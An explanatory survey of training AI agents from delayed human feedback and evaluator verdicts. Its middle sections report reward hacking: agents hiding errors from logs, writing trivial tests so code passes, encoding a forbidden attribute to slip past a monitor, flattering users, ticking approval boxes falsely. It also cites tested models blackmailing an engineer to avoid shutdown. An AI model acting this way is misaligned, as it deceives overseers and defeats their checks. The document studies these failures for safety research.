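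Eight people used BITE for two weeks and gave follow-up ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. Most changes in trust were downward, which participants attributed to checking other sources and reconsidering their options. The statistical evidence is weak ($p = 0.045$). BITE collects ratings but doesn't train a model on them. It has to monitor browsing and email to time its requests for ratings, but the browsing history stays on the user's computer unless they agree to share the relevant period.

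Follow-up ratings can also give the agent credit for changes it didn't cause. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. When rating how the advice made them feel on a five-point scale, people who had followed it gave scores about one point higher than people who hadn't. The difference was the same in the hobbies group, and overall well-being was no better after personal advice than after talking about hobbies. Without the control group, the follow-up ratings would have made the personal advice look more useful than it was.

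About 95% of those participants came back for the second session. Many more people can drop out when the delay is longer. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, only 439 of 1,182 people answered the second survey about a year later. The people who reply may differ from those who don't, and the study had to correct for this statistically.

A first rating can miss changes that follow-ups reveal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI designed to seek a relationship with the user improved people's mood at the time, but the effect shrank over repeated sessions and long-term well-being didn't improve. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training should account for such long-term effects, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes turning them into rewards or constraints.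 Both are proposals, and the main difficulty will be collecting enough reliable follow-ups to train on.

### Tasks that last for days

When the task itself is long, even the first complete result arrives late. *KLong* (2026) trains agents to reproduce research code, which can take more than 12 hours per attempt. At that rate, 100 rounds of practice would take 50 days. *KLong* saves time by starting with short time limits and raising them in stages, but this again requires judging work before it is complete, which a model does using a rubric.

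*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested agents on a simulated wholesale business that runs for 90 days. Each run receives one grade, the change in the value of the business. If the agent delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant reduces its orders over the following weeks. Only three of 16 leading models made more money on average than a fixed buying rule: GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

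The agents' notes were often better than their decisions. In a closer study of nine models, Bansal and colleagues examined 323 runs in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 runs, the agent wrote that falling orders were linked to its own short deliveries, but it protected all its customers within the next three days in only 12 of those. Someone who judged the notes halfway through would have approved of many agents that later lost the customers.

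A simulation can also rerun the same business from any morning with a different decision, which is impossible with a real business. Two models had recommended extra orders in their own notes but mostly hadn't placed them. When the researchers placed those orders, the result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue from mornings in recorded runs. On a business it hadn't trained on, the share of runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase may be due to chance. The trained agent protected its customers more consistently, but it still stocked too little early on and had to make emergency purchases at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

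## Learning what evaluators approve instead of what they want

The accounts department wants expense claims that are true and follow the rules, but the agent never trains on that goal directly. An evaluator sees some record of an attempt, forms an opinion of it and turns that opinion into a verdict. A reward model learns to predict the verdicts, and the policy learns to get high predictions. Each step is a proxy for the one before it and can fail in its own way.

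*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities. $R^*$ is what people really want, $R^{\text{human}}$ is the rating a person gives, and $R^{\text{train}}$ is the reward used in training. For the dinner claim where the agent ticked the approval box itself, $R^*$ is 0 because no manager approved the meal. $R^{\text{human}}$ is 1 if the evaluator looked only at the final screen. If many evaluators did the same, the reward model may predict an $R^{\text{train}}$ of 0.9 for any claim that looks like this one.

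Training raises $R^{\text{train}}$, which also raises $R^*$ as long as the three agree, as they probably do for most attempts. But an agent that tries thousands of variations will sometimes find one where they disagree, and training then reinforces it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that the agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

### What the evaluator can't see

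The best-known example is a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked like a grasp on video. The agent didn't need to understand cameras to learn this, because evaluators preferred clips that looked like a grasp and this was one way to produce them. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let evaluators judge depth. A cue like this helps only after someone has noticed what the evaluators are missing.

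Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when evaluators see only part of an attempt. Their evaluator sees a record $o(\tau)$ of the trajectory $\tau$, forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and judges the attempt by the return they expect under that belief:

$$R_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(\tau))}\left[R(\tau')\right]$$

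Standard training then finds the policy with the highest $R_{\text{obs}}$ on average, which is the policy whose attempts look best.

In one example, an agent installs two pieces of software, and the evaluator reads only the log. The first installation always works. The agent can then stop, for a total of 1 point, or try the second, which brings the total to 11 if it works and −4 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages during the second installation, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. Hiding a failure lowers the total by one more point, to −5, because people dislike having failures hidden from them. If the log contains nothing about the second installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the first or tried the second and hid the failure.

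The table shows two cases. In one, the second installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. In the other, that installation works one time in ten, and the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 90%.

| | Case 1: true value | Case 1: how it looks | Case 2: true value | Case 2: how it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
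| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case the agent should make the attempt and log any errors, but hiding them looks better, so training produces an agent that hides them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the policy looks better than the best one because evaluators overestimate it more. In the second case the agent should stop. But stopping leaves a silent log, which a suspicious evaluator takes for a hidden failure, so training produces an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, with full logging, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is *overjustification*: the agent gives up real value so that evaluators won't underestimate it.

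If what happened fully determines the record, and training picks a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy provably shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Making the evaluator more suspicious therefore doesn't solve the problem in general. In this example, an agent no longer gains by hiding errors once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 83%, but an evaluator that suspicious also penalises an agent that sensibly stopped.

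An algorithm could account for what the evaluator was able to see. Lang and colleagues tested one in four small simulated cases where standard training had failed, and it found the best policy in three. In the fourth, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of verdicts can show whether the evaluator values the two differently. They attributed one of the three successes to luck because the verdicts didn't determine the best policy there either. The algorithm was also given the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs, and nobody knows exactly what a real reviewer believes about a log of several thousand lines.

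Giving evaluators more information is more practical. This can be expensive, but not every attempt needs it. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few costly judgements based on the full facts with many cheaper ones. For the expense agent, reviewers might open the list of approvals for one claim in twenty and judge the rest from the screen alone.

Language-model agents add a further difficulty because they often write part of the record that evaluators read. Lang and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the agent can't directly change what evaluators read. The false Gold-member note in Cao and colleagues' airline tests is an example of an agent adding to the record. Those tests didn't train the agents, so they can't show that human approval caused the false note. But evaluators who relied on such notes would have approved the work, and training on their approval would have reinforced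 writing the notes as well.

### Mistakes in judgement

Evaluators can judge wrongly even when they have all the information they need, particularly when they are short of time. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes these mistakes more common. They used programming problems and questions about long passages, both with known answers.

For the reading task, they trained Llama-2-7B to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. They did this twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, they trained a model of similar size and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, to imitate how their evaluators checked code. For each task, evaluators judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the answers came from before or after training. The reading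 evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes for each answer. The programming evaluators were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The second pair of columns covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

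| | All judgements that were mistaken, before | After | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540. The researchers also trained models using the true answers as the reward, and these models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

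Researchers dispute how much this reveals about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the reading model was trained on only the opening of each passage, which wasn't enough to determine the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the passage. Under these conditions, the model can't learn to answer correctly and can only increase its reward by sounding correct. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

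Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, using a newer model that could take in the whole passage and giving the reward model the passage too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying flat. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the missing text mattered. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. The original study's first author told them that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier work had lacked it too. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument.

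Wen and colleagues did find that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. Their figures are poor evidence of how often normal training produces such models, but better evidence about the narrower situation in which neither the agent nor the reward model has the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. An expense agent that can't look up approvals would be in much the same position if it were trained on a reward model that can't look them up either.

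In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

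The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an invented example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher overall as long as user ratings have less than a third of the total weight. Above that, even with both signals unchanged, training favours the flattering reply.

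Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it, but this trial measured the same kind of approval as the new reward. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and it released the update because the users had responded well. It later added such tests and decided that behaviour problems could block a release even when the user numbers look good. This account comes from OpenAI itself, and no experiment separated the effects of the update's changes, so the thumbs ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but this has not been proven.

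### Collecting praise instead of finishing

A trainer's approval can be reasonable and still teach the wrong behaviour if the algorithm tries to accumulate as much praise as possible. Trainers tend to give more positive reward than negative. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found this pattern in 45 of 46 trainers from earlier experiments with *Tetris* and the Mountain Car task. They included eight people whose *Tetris* agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

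Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal. The trainer gives it 1 point for each of the first four steps in the right direction and 10 points for the fifth, which reaches the goal and ends the attempt. The robot could also walk in a circle. The trainer praises the parts of the circle that lead towards the goal and is less consistent about punishing the rest, so circling earns 0.5 points a step on average. An endless supply of $r$ points a step has a return of

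$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

which gives these totals:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Walk to the goal | Circle forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 13.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 14 | unlimited |

A robot that gives little weight to future praise goes to the goal, but one with a discount factor above about 0.96 gets more reward by never arriving, because arriving ends the praise. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem.

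Knox and Stone first tested it on 19 reward models learned from people who had trained Mountain Car agents. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 of them did. But those people had trained short-sighted agents and might have given different feedback to far-sighted ones. So Knox and Stone had people train robots in real time on a small grid, with discount factors from 0 to 1. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one circuit with a positive total reward. Trainers did try to adapt. Most of those with far-sighted robots gave more punishment than praise, but half of the trainers who mostly punished still created a positive circuit.

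Comparing clips doesn't avoid the problem. If two clips are equally long, adding 0.5 to the score of every step raises both totals by the same amount, so the Bradley-Terry formula makes the same predictions as before. The comparisons therefore can't show whether an ordinary step should score slightly above or below zero. In a task that the agent can end, the difference may determine whether it ever finishes.

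One remedy is to make the robot short-sighted, as TAMER's agents already were. The other is to return the robot to the start when it reaches the goal and let the rewards continue. If the start is also five steps from the goal, repeated trips to the goal are worth about 276 points at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 50 for circling. When Knox and Stone changed the grid task this way, robots with a discount factor of 0.99 did about as well as short-sighted ones.

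The far-sighted robots also learned more about the goal itself. Of the 19 successfully trained robots with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the goal every time when started from ten different squares off the usual route. When the researchers blocked that route, nine of the 19 found another, compared with one of 14 at a discount factor of 0.9 and none at lower values. But the grid had only 30 squares, few enough for the algorithm to re-evaluate all of them about 40 times per step. The robots did much worse with an algorithm that concentrated on nearby squares, as larger tasks usually require.

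### Pushing a reward model too far

A reward model makes mistakes even if the evaluators' verdicts are perfect, because it learns from a limited number of them. Training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, including outputs that the reward model overrates by mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect for language models. The researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators, trained a second reward model to imitate it, and trained the policy on the second model's scores. They could then check the gold score at any point, which would have been far too expensive with people.

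The gold score first rises and then falls, even though the imitation's score keeps improving. For reinforcement learning, the curve is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that training started from, and $R$ is the improvement in the gold score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from.

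The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, chosen here for illustration, the peak is at a distance of about 2.7, where the policy has gained 1.36 points. At a distance of 5 the gain is only 0.98, at 7.4 it is zero, and at 10 the policy is 1.5 points worse than before training. The formula implies that the whole gain disappears at $e$ times the distance of the peak, or about 2.7 times as far, whatever the constants. A developer who watches only the imitation's score would not see the peak or the decline after it.

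Larger policies gained less from training because they were better to begin with, but they reached their peak at about the same distance and overshot by similar amounts. In these experiments, a penalty for drifting from the starting policy let the agent reach a higher imitation score at a given distance but didn't measurably raise the gold score there. The penalty can still stop the agent from drifting too far.

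Removing the separate reward model doesn't help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for one known flaw, a preference for long answers, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. In practice, developers have to choose where to stop, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the safe distance should grow with the number of comparisons.

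The usual answer is to collect new evaluations of the agent's latest behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did for *Pong* and Cabi and colleagues did for their robot arm. This works only if evaluators recognise the behaviour as bad, so it corrects the reward model's errors but not the errors evaluators make when their view is blocked or they misjudge what they see.

Ongoing human feedback can also hide how bad a reward model is, because people keep correcting the model while the agent trains. A stricter test is to freeze the reward model and train a new agent on it. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues did this with Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), and in some games the new agents earned high predicted rewards but low real scores. In *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues later found that the severity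 of such failures depends on the reward model's design and the trajectories it learned from. Developers who plan to reuse a reward model should probably run this test.

### Behaviour where nobody judged it

The last link is between the tasks evaluators judged and the tasks the agent will do later. Suppose the expense agent has learned to ask a manager before it ticks the approval box for a meal. It may have learned never to declare an approval that nobody gave, or only that meals need a message to a manager. Evaluators who see only meal claims will approve of its behavior in either case, and the difference will appear when the agent first handles a supplier's contract. An agent that can tell when it is being tested has even more scope to behave differently when it is not.

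Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this kind of carry-over in older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly when tested with fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude directly on similar dilemmas improved its score on the test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped.

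The experiments didn't test verdicts on completed tasks, so they apply to the expense agent only by analogy. They suggest that more verdicts on the same kind of case may improve the measured results without improving much else, and that explaining the reasons for a rule can affect behavior in more situations than examples of following it. It is too early to rely on this. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

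### Approving each step

Some reward hacks work only when several steps are combined. For example, an expense agent might switch off the activity log at the start and tick the approval box three steps later. Ticking the box with the log on would get the claim rejected, and switching off the log achieves nothing by itself. If the reviewer approves the finished claim, ordinary reinforcement learning credits both steps.

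*MONA* proposes to break this connection. Ordinary training chooses the action at step $h$ to maximise the first expression below, and MONA uses the second:

$$r_h + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>h} \gamma^{\,j-h} r_j\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad r^I_h + r^A_h$$

Here $r^I$ is any immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The discount factor is effectively zero, as in TAMER, because the overseer judges the action's future effects. The agent therefore earns nothing for switching off the log unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea at that moment, even if doing so would lead to an approved claim.

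Researchers at Google DeepMind compared the two methods in three settings designed to encourage cheating. Both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first setting, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its code passed these tests but did badly on better ones it hadn't seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. This pattern appeared across ten training runs for each method.

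In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Models with ordinary training scored higher than they could have without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor penalised almost nothing. They had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and to base the decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the original application, these models' performance fell sharply. Models trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect their performance.

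The third was a simple grid in which the agent had to push a block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a block go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view and collected the reward twice, while a MONA agent with good approval pushed in one block and finished. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agents that planned the fewest steps ahead did the intended task less reliably. Planning somewhat further ahead restored good performance, but planning too far ahead brought the cheating back.

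Approval also has to come from judging the plan, not its results. In the loan task, *MONA* tried basing approval on results by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the outcome. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy, which is why *MONA* objects to hindsight feedback such as RLHS.

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit in one step. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. So MONA does not solve the problems of evaluators' limited view and poor judgement. It makes these problems easier to manage only if developers choose steps small enough to judge accurately.

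The drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have marked it down, and a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. The experiments can't measure this loss, because their tasks had no brilliant strategies to miss. In the loan task, ignoring nationality lowered the score, but the agent was meant to ignore it. *MONA* did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to try better monitoring first.

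### Compared with a reward written in code

A reward written in code doesn't depend on camera angles or tired reviewers, but it is still a stand-in for the goal, because the programmer has to turn that goal into a formula. Wen and colleagues list two well-known examples. A boat in a racing game went in circles, hitting the same targets, and a program earned high marks for word overlap by writing summaries people could barely read.

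Human verdicts sometimes produce better behaviour than a written formula. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip that their simulated robot had learned from less than an hour of human comparisons. Their formula multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a factor for height and other movements. The robot trained on it flipped, but much less elegantly. This is only one trick, and the people who judged the elegance had developed the comparison method. But people's choices also produced better behaviour than the official reward for the four-legged robot and in the driving game.

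A backflip is easy to see and judge, so evaluators' approval closely matched what they wanted. A wrong answer about a long passage is much harder to catch in three minutes. Failures of a programmed reward can also be easier to notice than failures of a reward based on human evaluation. Anyone who watches the boat for a minute can see that something is wrong, but training an agent to satisfy its evaluators also makes its failures harder for people like them to catch. It therefore makes sense to let a program check any part of a goal that is a plain fact. Software can look up whether a manager approved the dinner, leaving the person in accounts time to judge whether it was a reasonable expense.

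## The skill and labour that evaluation takes

Software can look up whether a manager approved the client dinner, but somebody first has to decide that approval matters and write the lookup. The person in accounts who marks the claims does only part of the work. Others write the marking standards, build the practice software and the screens where reviewers read logs, and train the reward model on the verdicts.

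Judging attempts takes patience and knowledge of the task. AI companies often hire contractors to do this work through data firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people who do the better-paid work as office professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people who also have a full-time job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

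Writing a rubric requires knowing what good work looks like and describing it well enough that a stranger could recognise it. A program can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot's users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and then a list of everything that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

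Building environments and review tools is a job for software engineers. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenComputer* that the developer of a realistic desktop task has to think of a plausible goal, create the files, emails and browser history that go with it, and write code that inspects the result. They had AI agents do this for 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, with an average of seven checks per task. Reviewers also need software that makes long logs readable. Potato, an annotation program, converts logs from more than a dozen formats, displays changes to code and lets reviewers compare two agents side by side.

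Training and checking the reward model requires machine-learning engineers. They hold back some verdicts to test the model's predictions, read the attempts it rates highest, and ideally freeze the model and train a new agent on it. They also have to make sure that verdicts keep arriving. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues mention in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (2023) that a single labeller who departed from the usual schedule disrupted one of Christiano and colleagues' training runs.

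### Does an evaluator have to be a specialist?

Early experiments suggest that evaluators don't need special expertise. Some of TAMER's trainers couldn't program, and the contractors who trained Atari agents had read only a short description of each game.

A small pilot from 2011 suggests that evaluators need some preparation. For *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone recruited 16 students from a first-semester computer science course to teach an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart and to drive the Mountain Car up its hill. The students taught each task once by demonstration and once by pressing keys for reward and punishment. Demonstration produced better agents on both tasks.

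Feedback worked much better for students who had already taught the task by demonstration. When the researchers compared only the second method each student used, the difference between feedback and demonstration almost disappeared. After 11 students had finished, the researchers told the rest to give feedback often, and the agents trained by feedback improved. The agents trained by demonstration also improved, although the advice didn't concern them, so something else may have changed too. In the original TAMER study, where trainers had more preparation and a high score to beat, agents trained by feedback also did better.

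The evidence is thin, because the researchers didn't test for statistical significance and 14 of the 16 students on the cart task started with feedback, although the order was random. Still, it makes sense that feedback takes more practice, since steering a cart is like playing a video game and few people have ever trained anything by pressing two keys.

In all these tasks, anyone can see what went wrong, because the pole falls or the car rolls back. Mistakes in office work can be harder to spot. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators record themselves doing 850 computer tasks, which typically took about 120 steps. To create realistic failures, they paired each recording with the instruction for a slightly different task. In one case, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, and the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then recolouring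 and exporting it exactly as requested. A reviewer who checks only that the file exists and has the right colours will approve it.

These recordings averaged about 12 minutes, but the first review took 1.7 hours and a second took another 1.2. Even then, reviewers couldn't resolve their doubts about 327 of the 850 recordings paired with their own instructions, although the people recorded had been trying to do exactly what those instructions said. The researchers left those pairings out.

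Judging an agent's work can require even closer reading. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a 2026 test of agents that use tools and images, three experts in agent design judged 100 attempts. For each attempt, they looked for unexpected changes in the database, traced each one to the step that caused it, decided whether it broke the task's criteria, and checked every request the user made. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) requires every step to be judged on which part of the task it served, whether that part was possible at that point, and whether the step made progress. An attempt can have hundreds of steps and dozens of parts.

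Evaluators therefore often need to understand the work they are judging, but rarely reinforcement learning itself. The person in accounts may never have written code, but knows that a meal over $50 needs approval and where to look for it. Evaluating a legal brief takes a lawyer who can tell whether a cited case supports the argument. None of these studies compared an agent trained on specialists' verdicts with one trained on amateurs' verdicts for the same long task, so they don't show how much better the specialists' agent would be.

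### How much evaluators agree

Even experts disagree about some attempts. In *AgentRewardBench*, six researchers who specialise in web agents labelled attempts at web tasks. When a second researcher independently labelled one set of attempts, the two researchers agreed 89.3% of the time on whether an attempt had succeeded.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

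$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both people assigned labels at random in the same proportions. The experts judged about 42% of these attempts successful. If both labellers approved that share, they would agree by chance 51% of the time, so kappa is about 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

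Agreement can be far lower when quality is a matter of taste. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite an early language-model study in which researchers and paid freelancers agreed on 38% of judgements about sentiment and 46% of judgements about summaries. They were choosing the best of four texts, so random choices would have agreed 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another on only 60% of a small sample, so the freelancers were not simply careless.

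A common remedy is to have several people judge each attempt. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 97% of the time. But a majority vote can't correct a mistake that all the reviewers make, and three reviewers who see only the final screen will all miss the falsely ticked approval box.

Standards also have to stay the same from person to person and from week to week. In the *AgentHorizon* project, the company that supplied the annotators estimated 1,960 hours, but the work took 6,077 because getting reviewers to apply the same standards required extra rounds of review. The practitioners' guide on hamel.dev recommends an approach that takes less work, letting one expert who understands the users make all the decisions about quality. This removes disagreement between reviewers but leaves nobody to notice the expert's blind spots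 or changes of mind. Showing the expert some old attempts again, without the earlier verdicts, would at least reveal the changes of mind.

Fatigue probably makes evaluators' verdicts worse, but nobody seems to have measured by how much in reinforcement learning. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no such study in 2023. Research on surveys and other labelling work has found that people's answers change markedly late in a session, and some people start giving the same answer whatever the question. If an agent usually succeeds, an evaluator who labels every attempt "success" may be hard to catch, because that label is nearly always right.

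Researchers often avoid these problems by replacing the evaluator with a program that picks the clip with the higher true reward. Its choices are never late or affected by fatigue, distraction or misunderstanding of the task. This makes it easy to compare algorithms fairly, but it can understate how much human feedback they need. In the 2017 experiments, a human choice was sometimes only half as useful as a simulated one.

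### More feedback and a worse agent

Making evaluation more engaging might ease the shortage of feedback. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, tested this with 51 people who trained *Tetris* agents over the internet for up to a week. One group used the ordinary screen. A second group also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and a third saw a chart of how uncertain the agent was about each move.

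| | Feedback compared with the ordinary screen | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | | 926.5 |
| Chart of performance | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Chart of uncertainty | 390% more | 645.1 |

People who saw the uncertainty chart gave by far the most feedback, yet their agents did worst. The way the software calculated uncertainty may explain this. It measured how much the current board differed from the most similar boards that had already received feedback, so pressing either key shrank the bar, whether the judgement was right or wrong. These trainers also spread their feedback over a wider range of boards, including many with a tall stack in the middle, where Li and colleagues think feedback was of little use.

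The increases in feedback were statistically significant, but the differences in performance weren't, and with 16 to 19 people in each group, they could easily have arisen by chance. The study is still a useful warning for anyone who manages evaluators, because showing reviewers a count of their verdicts per hour will probably lead them to give more verdicts.

### What the hours cost

The cost of human verdicts is a simple product:

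$$\text{cost} = \text{attempts} \times \frac{\text{minutes per review}}{60} \times \text{reviewers per attempt} \times \text{hourly pay}$$

Pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares rates platforms advertised in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the typical rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

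Suppose a developer wants verdicts on 5,000 attempts. If each attempt is a ten-second clip that a reviewer can watch and judge in 15 seconds, the reviews would take about 21 hours in total. If each is a two-hour agent task that also takes two hours to review, they would take 10,000 hours.

| | Hourly pay | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second clip | $24 | $500 | $1,500 |
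| Two-hour task | $24 | $240,000 | $720,000 |
| Two-hour task | $300 | $3 million | $9 million |

Reviewing the long task costs 480 times as much at the same pay, and would take a single reviewer five or six years of full-time work. The two hours per log is a guess. Reading a log might take less time, since an agent may spend much of its time waiting for pages to load, but the *AgentHorizon* reviewers took almost nine times as long as the recordings lasted. Skimming each log in ten minutes would reduce the lowest cost estimate for the long task to $20,000, but reviewers would presumably miss more errors.

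Large developers can afford such sums. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or three hours' work at $45 an hour, the starting rate in one advertisement that led to a Mercor job. Many contractors therefore seem to do this work part-time or can't get more hours.

The advertised rate also leaves out unpaid time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training and time spent waiting for work among its complaints. Someone who is paid $24 an hour for eight hours but spends two more in unpaid training averages $19.20 an hour. A union has an interest in publicising bad conditions, but the report also says that workers value the flexibility.

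Some of the complaints, including time pressure, inadequate training and unclear standards for workers' own performance, are directly relevant to the quality of verdicts. 凤凰网 reports on a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her marketing work to AI. Mercor required monitoring software on her computer, and nobody told her whose model she was training. She liked the job and the pay, but the project stopped without warning two days after she started.

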